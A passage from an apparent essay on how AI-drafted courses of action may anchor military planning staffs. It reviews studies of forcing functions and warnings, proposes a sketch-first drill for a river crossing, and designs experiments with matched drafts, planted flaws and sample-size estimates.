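Early access also had a drawback. Teams that had the AI from the start wrote only about 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 for teams without it. A staff might avoid this by sketching its own options first, then adding the model's before choosing which COAs to develop. Huang and colleagues had no group that did this, so it is a guess that a staff would get both benefits. The model's instructions also differed between stages, which may explain part of the gap between early and late access.

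### Other ways to make people think

Writing your own answer first is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes you think before you can accept advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these. In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

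Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing function | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing functions more than tripled people's success rate, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI. Across all the questions, forcing functions made almost no difference. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that forcing functions reduced success on the rest from about 72% to 67%. People who thought harder apparently rejected some good advice as well as bad advice.

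The three methods worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting half a minute. Answering first may still be better for a staff because, unlike waiting, it leaves them with a sketch.

People who enjoy difficult thinking benefited most from the forcing functions. When the AI was wrong, only they improved significantly at the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. They also liked the forcing functions less than immediate suggestions. In general, people handled bad advice best with the versions they liked least. A staff that chooses its own procedure may therefore first drop the step that helps most.

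Later results are mixed. The review *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The forcing functions were least effective for people who don't enjoy difficult thinking. The review also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. A model's explanation of why the low banks are too soft may not help a staff much unless it also gives the soil report and page number.

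A related technique, "consider the opposite", is to list reasons your current judgment could be wrong. An officer who favors the assault at the bridge would have to explain how it could fail, much as in a premortem.

The closest test with AI-written plans used two milder kinds of question. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for office writing tasks, some with planted errors. One group had to identify what each plan assumed, a second had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third had to do both, and a fourth did neither.

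People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who answered "what if" questions, but the difference was small (0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1). They did not do significantly better than people who answered no questions. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no questions. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, which again suggests that how helpful people find an exercise is a poor guide to how well it works.

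Another option is a warning that doesn't require people to do anything. In Huang and colleagues' study, one group saw a reminder after every AI response that the response might be inaccurate or incomplete. The share of submitted sentences that closely matched the AI's text fell from 65% to 47%, but the experts' ratings didn't change detectably. Accuracy cues and warning colors reportedly worked better in the trial of behavioral nudges with 72 AI-trained physicians, producing a gain of 7.6 points.

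A warning on every answer makes people trust the AI less in general. To help them reject bad advice, warnings have to appear more often on bad advice than on good. That is feasible for diagnoses, where developers can check a model's record on similar cases. No such record exists for a river crossing, so the staff would have no basis for coloring the whole plan green or red. They could perhaps mark individual claims instead, such as a travel time that nobody has checked against the map.

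### What human-first costs

Thinking first takes longer. Qin and colleagues' participants took about a quarter longer when they wrote their own ideas first. The doctors who answered first took about a minute longer per case, on cases that took around eleven minutes. A staff can avoid most of this delay by running the model while the officers sketch their own courses of action.

Officers may also become attached to what they have written. People in advice experiments usually stay too close to their own first estimates, and officers would probably find their own plan harder to give up than a number. The doctors, however, seem to have been fairly willing to change their answers. After they saw the AI's response, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83, but 61 cases had started with full marks and could not have risen.

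Keeping the sketches short should limit officers' attachment to them. An officer who has spent ten minutes on a page has less to defend than one who has spent two hours on a full plan. Removing the names may also help.

A more basic objection is that planning before consulting the model wastes effort when the model is clearly better. If a tool had a long record of planning good river crossings, a tired staff might do best to start from its plan and look for faults, as the AI-first doctors in effect did. No general language model has such a record. Where a tool has one for a narrower job, such as calculating how long a column of vehicles takes to cross, there is little reason to make officers guess first.

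### A drill for the river brigade

The river brigade has three hours to develop COAs. Suppose it spends the first hour on the following drill.

For the sealed sketches, the operations, intelligence, artillery, engineer and logistics officers each take 20 minutes to sketch a plan for the crossing, alone and without AI. Each sketch fits on one page and covers the main effort, the axis, the phasing and the assumption that worries the officer most. The officers hand in their sketches before anyone talks. The commander states any firm limits, such as the deadline, beforehand but doesn't share personal preferences until the sketches are in.

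During the same 20 minutes, someone outside the room opens a new chat and gives the model the division's order, the intelligence reports and the terrain data, but not the sketches or the staff's notes about its preferred plan. If a model helped write the mission analysis, it is better to supply the original documents instead, because the analysis may have omitted a crossing site that they include. The person running the chat asks for several short concepts, including one that assumes the bridge is gone, and copies them onto the same one-page form that the officers used.

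**Comparison by feature (20 minutes).** The staff lays out all the pages without names and fills in a table. It might look like this:

| Source | Main effort | Axis | Phasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Storm the bridge | Highway | Shell the far bank, then assault |
| Artillery | Storm the bridge | Highway | Lay smoke, then assault |
| Intelligence | Save the bridge from demolition | Highway | Raid the explosives at night, then assault |
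| Logistics | Storm the bridge | Highway | Shell the far bank, then assault |
| Engineer | Cross at the low banks | Low banks, then upriver | Start a diversion, cross at night, attack from behind |
| Model, main concept | Storm the bridge | Highway | Shell the far bank, then assault |
| Model, bridge gone | Cross at the low banks | Low banks | Cross at night, then build the floating bridge |

Storming the bridge would win a vote, since it appears on four of the seven pages. But those pages are not independent evidence, because the officers all trained in the same doctrine and the model learned from similar writing. The staff should first use the table to see which kinds of plan it has, then discuss which is best.

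**An option that differs from both (20 minutes).** The staff looks for what the officers' sketches and the model's main concept have in common. Here, they all end with the division driving over the highway bridge. The model's other concept avoids this only because the operator told it that the bridge was gone. So the staff plans for the division to cross elsewhere even though the bridge is still standing. The brigade puts the floating bridge across at the low banks, defends it against the enemy reserve and sends the division over it, while a small force keeps the defenders at the highway bridge busy.

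This plan may be bad. The engineer might calculate that one floating bridge can't carry the division's vehicles in time, and the staff would then drop the plan after ten minutes. If the plan works, the commander has an alternative that neither the officers nor the model would have proposed unprompted.

The staff then has two hours to choose two COAs and develop them properly. It can use the model for the details, but it must add any new concept the model suggests to the table before including it in a plan. The table would then be one of the fixed checkpoints Chapa and Cantu recommend.

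Nobody has tested the whole drill, and the evidence for its parts varies:

| Step | Evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed sketches | Students had more ideas in more categories when working alone, and people who wrote first overlapped less with the AI | Officers' sketches will include more crossing sites |
| Separate model run | Models copied doctors' answers after seeing them | Keeping both sides apart leads to a better final plan |
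| Comparison before choosing | Student teams gained from AI ideas that arrived before they chose | Main effort, axis and phasing are the right features to compare |
| Removing names | None from a planning staff | Officers will judge the plans more fairly |
| An option that differs from both | Chess experts found the better move once the familiar one was impossible | Deliberately dropping a shared assumption has a similar effect |

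With only 12 hours, the brigade has about 40 minutes to develop COAs and can't spend an hour on this. It could give the officers five minutes to sketch plans while the model runs, then take five minutes to check whether all the plans cross at the same place. If so, the commander can ask for one that crosses somewhere else before deciding.

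## How would one test whether a plan was anchored on an AI draft?

The obvious test is to compare a staff's finished plan with the model's draft and count what they have in common. The Army's battle laboratory at Fort Leavenworth made such a count in a fiscal year 2000 experiment. Officers drew a COA themselves, and software (not a language model) expanded it into a timetable that could run to hundreds of tasks. Rasch, Kott and Forbus (2002) report in *AI on the Battlefield* that the officers changed only 10% to 15% of the entries, and interpret this as a sign that the officers agreed with the rest.

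The officers may have checked the entries they left alone, but they would have left just as many alone if they had stopped checking. They also had trouble understanding the timetable, which was unusually long.

A plan can also match a draft because both follow the same doctrine or start from the same mission analysis. If nearly every trained staff would shell the far bank before an assault, shelling in both documents is no evidence of copying. It helps to also test staffs that see no draft. If their plans match the draft on four features and the plans of staffs that read it match on seven, the draft probably made a difference. But the staffs that read it may have adopted its ideas because those ideas were better than anything they would have thought of, which is justified acceptance.

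### Two drafts for one river

A better design uses two drafts of equal quality. For the river crossing, a model writes both in the same format and at the same length. A panel of experienced planners rates them, and the organizers revise the weaker one until the ratings match. They then randomly assign each staff to draft A, draft B or no draft, and give every staff the same order, map and deadline.

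The drafts have to differ on a list of features, each with two defensible answers:

| Feature | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing site | Highway bridge | Low banks downstream |
| Start | Dawn | Midnight |
| Artillery | Long bombardment first | Silent until the enemy fires |
| Lead troops | Tanks | Infantry |
| Engineers' first job | Find the explosives | Build the floating bridge |
| Deception | False radio traffic | Diversion at the other site |
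| Drones | Watch the enemy reserve | Watch the far bank |
| Stopping the enemy reserve | Artillery on the road | Infantry with antitank missiles |
| Brigade's own reserve | Kept together | Split in two |
| The town | Clear it | Go around it |

The organizers should fix this list before any staff starts planning. Otherwise they could pick the features that happened to match.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose every staff ends up with either A's or B's version of each feature, and the averages are:

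| Staffs | Features matching A | Features matching B |
|---|---|---|
| Shown draft A | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| Shown draft B | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Shown no draft | 5 | 5 |

The pull is 6.5 − 3.5 = 3 features out of ten. That is 30% of the distance between the drafts, a measure much like the anchoring index for numbers. Doctrine can't explain the pull, because all the staffs share the same doctrine and were randomly assigned their drafts.

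Suppose doctrine favors draft A, so that staffs without a draft match A on 7 of 10 features. Staffs shown A might then match it on 8.5, and staffs shown B might match A on 5.5. Someone who looked only at the A staffs would see 85% agreement and suspect heavy copying. Someone who looked only at the B staffs would see that they matched their own draft on 4.5 features and might conclude that they had mostly ignored it. Comparing the two groups cancels out the effect of doctrine and gives a pull of 3 features, the difference between 8.5 and 5.5.

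As with the weight of advice, very different behavior can produce the same average. If three staffs in ten copied all ten features of the draft and the other seven ignored it, matching it on five, the average would also be (0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 5) = 6.5. So the organizers should publish each staff's result along with the average.

The features also differ in importance and aren't independent. A staff that moves the crossing downstream will almost have to change the engineers' first job and may well change the lead troops, so one decision can count as three. The crossing site should be reported separately, because a draft that influences where the drones look but not where the brigade crosses does little harm.

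A pull of 3 shows that an arbitrary choice of draft changed the plan, but it does not by itself prove that the staffs were biased. A staff that has read only draft A knows that A is workable, and with three hours to develop COAs it may be sensible to keep much of it. To test whether the staffs judged the draft on its merits, the organizers could give some of them a version with a serious flaw, such as a schedule that needs two floating bridges when the brigade owns one. If staffs match the flawed version as closely as the sound one, they would apparently have kept the draft however bad it was.

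Staffs may also keep an AI draft to save typing. Requiring every staff to write its final plan on a blank form would remove some of that incentive, though reworking the artillery schedule would still take time.

### Changing the author and the order

In the design so far, a staff could follow the draft because it came early or because a machine wrote it. To separate anchoring from automation bias, other staffs should receive the same two drafts under a human officer's name. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the pull is 3 features with the AI label and 2 with the human label. Then a pull of 2 features occurs under either label, and the AI label adds 1 more. The AI label could instead reduce the pull if officers distrust AI.

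When a draft is labeled as human work, the named author should be a planner about as senior as the staff, because they might defer to the rank of, say, a colonel at division headquarters. The organizers could avoid lying by having a real officer read, approve and sign each draft.

A further group of staffs would see a draft only after recording their own options. The organizers can then measure how far each staff moves toward the draft, as studies of the weight of advice do for numbers, and calculate the pull as before. If the pull falls from 3 features to 1, recording options first gives some protection. The staffs without a draft should get a pause to revise their plans at the same point. Otherwise the organizers can't separate the effect of the draft from the effect of a second look, which was a problem in Everett and colleagues' trial with doctors.

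### The closest experiments so far

No published or registered experiment seems to have given planning staffs two equally good drafts. The closest, reported about twenty years ago in Hayes, Larson and Ravinder's *Weasel*, tested a program that used fixed rules to list possible enemy COAs, such as different ways of spreading a battalion's companies across the approaches to its position. Eighteen members of the Army and Air Force each worked alone through three scenarios. Depending on the procedure, they either listed COAs by hand before seeing the program's list or saw the list at the start.

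In one scenario, the program's list left out every COA in which the enemy defended all the approaches. Five people made the same omission after seeing the list (though one sentence in the paper gives the number as three), and three of the five were experts. Only one person made it when working by hand.

Four of those five had written their own list before seeing the program's, but the experiment was too small to show whether the order mattered. Hayes and colleagues used two procedures that began with the person's own list and one that began with the program's. If they spread the procedures evenly, about 12 people worked on this scenario human-first and six worked AI-first. Four out of 12 is a worse rate than one out of six, but even if order made no difference, one would expect three or four of the five to come from the larger group.

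Hayes and colleagues' experiment followed up work on flight-planning software that sometimes suggested fuel-saving but unnecessarily risky routes. In that earlier work, people were less likely to accept a bad route if they had explored the problem before seeing it. *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* repeated the work with 27 airline dispatchers instead of the original 30 pilots. Hayes and colleagues suspect that a single risky plan is more dangerous than an incomplete list. A COA drafted by a model can have both problems, since it is one plan and leaves out the alternatives.

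The best template for an experiment with planted flaws is Qazi and colleagues' trial with doctors in Pakistan. *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the registered plan for that trial. The researchers published their main outcome and scoring rules about three weeks before the trial was due to start, so they couldn't later choose whichever score gave the most striking result. An experiment with military staffs could copy both the planted errors and the advance registration.

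### What to measure

No one measure covers everything that matters about a plan.

| Measure | How to get it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct COAs | Planners who don't know which draft a staff saw sort its COAs by main effort, axis and phasing | Whether the extra COAs were throwaways |
| Features copied | Compare the final plan with the list of ten | Whether the copied features were good, and any option absent from both drafts |
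| Planted flaws caught | Put errors in the draft and see which survive | Whether the staff looked beyond the draft's basic idea |
| Time until the first rival option | An observer notes when someone proposes a different main effort or axis | Whether anybody took the proposal seriously |
| Plan quality | Play the plan several times against the same opponent | What else the commander could have chosen |

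Human judges should count the COAs, since embedding scores don't work well on plans in a standard format. Someone should first rewrite all the plans in the same style so that the judges can't recognize a model's prose. Judges can agree closely on some things. When two evaluators scored lists of enemy COAs for Hayes and colleagues, their scores correlated at 0.90 to 0.99, depending on the scenario. But they were scoring quality, which may be easier than deciding whether two plans are really different.

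If only caught flaws are counted, a staff that rejects the whole draft will get a perfect score. The organizers should therefore also count how many sound features each staff rejects. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) used a similar idea in an experiment on AI writing suggestions, some with built-in flaws. Its main comparison covered 129 students, who had to accept or reject each of eight suggestions. Half also had to justify each decision in writing.

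That procedure gives clean data, but having to decide on each suggestion may make people more careful than they would be with most commercial writing tools, which let them accept all the suggestions at once. A staff that had to tick "accept" or "reject" beside all ten features would no longer be using the draft as staffs normally do. It is safer to infer the decisions afterward from the final plan.

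The timing measure has worked with groups the size of a staff. *Early Decisions and Concurrent Option Comparison in Problem Solving Groups* (Lussier, 1992) studied groups of eleven Army captains at a staff school. They had about five hours to plan how to buy, place and staff a new training device within a budget. In each class, one more student watched and noted when the group identified its COAs. Groups that considered more than one COA had identified them after 2 hours and 37 minutes, on average.

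Only 28 of the 72 groups with usable notes ever proposed a rival option. An average time to the first rival leaves out the groups that never thought of one, and those groups matter most here. The organizers should report the share of staffs that had proposed a rival option by each hour, so that the staffs that never did still count.

### Why a narrower search can produce a better plan

Lussier also ran a version in which groups had to settle on a rough plan early. They spent 90 minutes sketching three COAs, chose one, and used most of the remaining time to develop it and look for errors. These 33 groups averaged 434 points, compared with 309 for the 73 earlier groups, a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Every early-decision group produced a plan that delivered some training, while about one in six of the earlier groups produced a plan that delivered none.

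The groups explored for less time but did much better, probably because a workable plan with its mistakes removed is better than a cleverer one that nobody has checked. An experimenter who measured only how long groups kept their options open would have judged the method harmful. Lussier notes that the method should help most when several good solutions exist and errors in the details have serious consequences. A river crossing has many details to get wrong but may not have several good solutions.

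Lussier did not assign the groups at random, and the early-decision groups took part later than the others, which weakens the comparison. The early-decision groups also had to sketch three COAs before committing to one, which a staff with a single AI draft may never do.

Quality scores alone can mislead in the opposite direction. In the scenario with the incomplete list of enemy COAs, people's average quality score was slightly higher with the program than without it, even though five of them had dropped an important possibility. A commander who saw only the average would not have noticed the omission.

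The number of distinct COAs and the quality of the plan should be reported together. If staffs with a draft produce fewer distinct COAs but better plans, a brigade short of time should probably accept the trade. If the plans are equally good, the draft has saved some time but left the commander with fewer options. If the plans are also worse, the draft has done harm. The wargame should also include an enemy who expects the most obvious plan, because a predictable plan may look excellent against an opponent who isn't trying to predict it.

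### How many staffs?

Six officers on the same staff produce one plan together, so they supply one observation. Counting them as six would make chance differences look like real ones. Even if each officer filled in a separate questionnaire, their answers would be alike because they discuss the plan with each other. With a correlation of 0.5 between members of a staff, the sample size has to be divided by 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.5, or 3.5. A sample of 156 officers is then equivalent to only about 45 independent ones.

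For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation for the number of staffs needed in each is:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation among staffs. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a real one. For a *d* of 0.8, the formula gives 24.5 staffs per arm of the experiment, and a correction for small samples raises this to about 26. With six officers per staff, each arm needs 156 officers. An experiment with three arms (draft A, draft B and no draft) needs 78 staffs, or 468 officers. If *d* is 0.5, each arm needs about 64 staffs.

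If the number of matches with draft A has a standard deviation of 2.5 (another invented figure) among staffs that saw the same draft, an effect of 0.8 standard deviations is a pull of 2 features. The pull of 3 features in the example would be 1.2 standard deviations, and 12 staffs in each arm would be enough to detect it.

Testing for automation bias takes many more staffs, because it compares two pulls, each of which is already a difference between two groups. With the same standard deviation, detecting that the AI label changes the pull by two features takes about 50 staffs in each of four groups (A and B under the AI label, and A and B under the human label), or about 200 staffs and 1,200 officers in total. Detecting a change of one feature would take four times as many.

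Organizers should also expect that some staffs will not produce usable results. Lussier scheduled 80 groups for the original experiment and got usable results from 73. Because those groups were split among four conditions, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 150 points between any two conditions. The largest difference it found was 70 points.

Most military trials have been far smaller. The mission analysis experiment in Small Wars Journal compared one staff working without AI to one much smaller team working with it, so any difference could have come from the AI, the team's size or the particular students.

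### Cheaper versions

Testing single planners instead of staffs reduces the number of officers needed by a factor of six. Twenty-six officers per arm could each plan alone for an hour, and 200 could address the question about labels. But a test of individuals can't show how discussion affects anchoring. A staff might do better because the engineer objects to the bridge, or worse because an early consensus discourages objections. Price and colleagues went further and used civilian employees, which is fine for testing a screen layout but tells you little about officers trained in the same doctrine.

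Giving officers a list of options makes the task shorter still. In *The Pentagon Computerized Process Tracing Experiment*, Mintz (2012) had high-ranking officers on a leadership course use a matrix on a computer to choose among four ways of combating terrorism. A similar exercise, with one of four river crossings marked as the AI's recommendation, could fit within a class period. It would show whether officers follow the recommendation, but not whether a draft stops them from thinking of the low banks, because all four crossings would already be on the screen.

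Puzzles with known answers are another shortcut. In *Computer-based ‘mental set’ tasks*, Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly propose studying design fixation with computer tasks that are closer to the water-jar puzzles than to the usual open-ended design problems. Researchers could use such tasks to quickly compare many possible remedies, such as warnings or short breaks, but any that worked would still need a trial on real plans.

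A crossover, in which each staff plans once with a draft and once without, halves the number of officers needed. Rasch and colleagues did this with eight officers in two groups of four, which swapped between manual planning and the software on consecutive days with similar scenarios. They say their results have no statistical weight because there were too few runs, the officers' personalities differed, the teams got to know each other between the two days, and officers might have forgotten their software training by the time they used it.

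Anchoring adds a worse problem. A staff that read a draft on Tuesday may plan the same way on Wednesday without one, and Wednesday's plan would then not show how the staff plans unaided. Rosbach and colleagues could show pathologists the same images again after two weeks because one tissue sample looks much like another, but officers would remember the terrain. A crossover therefore needs two different scenarios of equal difficulty, with half the staffs starting unaided. Even then, the results from the first day are the most trustworthy.

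### Borrowing a staff college

Classes at a staff college are probably the best compromise. Lussier was able to run more than a hundred groups through the exercise in a two-year project because it was part of the course. Student staffs are real groups with some training in the planning process, although they lack a commander they have worked for and no lives depend on their plan.

Scores can depend heavily on whether the students in a group are classmates. In earlier runs of the same exercise, groups of strangers from different classes scored 410 and groups of classmates scored 285, a 125-point gap as large as the gain from deciding early. Lussier had seen the classmates bicker and blame one another. An experiment that gave draft A to classmates and draft B to strangers could not separate the effect of the draft from the effect of the group, so the organizers should assign drafts at random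 within each type of group.

Students also talk at lunch, and if an officer who read draft B mentions the low banks to a friend with draft A, the two groups' plans will become more alike and the measured effect of the drafts will shrink. All the staffs should therefore plan at the same hour. Students without a draft may also ask a model on their own phones, so the organizers need to collect the phones or at least ask afterward whether anyone used one.

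The organizers should compare staffs by the draft they received, whether or not they used it. Leaving out staffs that ignored their draft could bias the comparison, because those staffs may differ in ability from the rest. In Lussier's results, among groups under pressure to compare several COAs, those that did so scored 324 on average and those that didn't scored 263. The better groups had probably been more willing to follow instructions, since groups under no pressure scored 345 and almost none of them compared COAs.

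A fixed draft on paper is also less realistic than a chat window, where a staff can ask for changes or a different plan. Letting staffs write their own prompts would be more realistic, but each would then see a different draft and nobody could calculate the pull. One compromise is to give every staff draft A or B as the model's opening answer and let the conversation continue from there. If the model supplies the low banks as soon as someone asks for an alternative, the experiment would show how many staffs ask.
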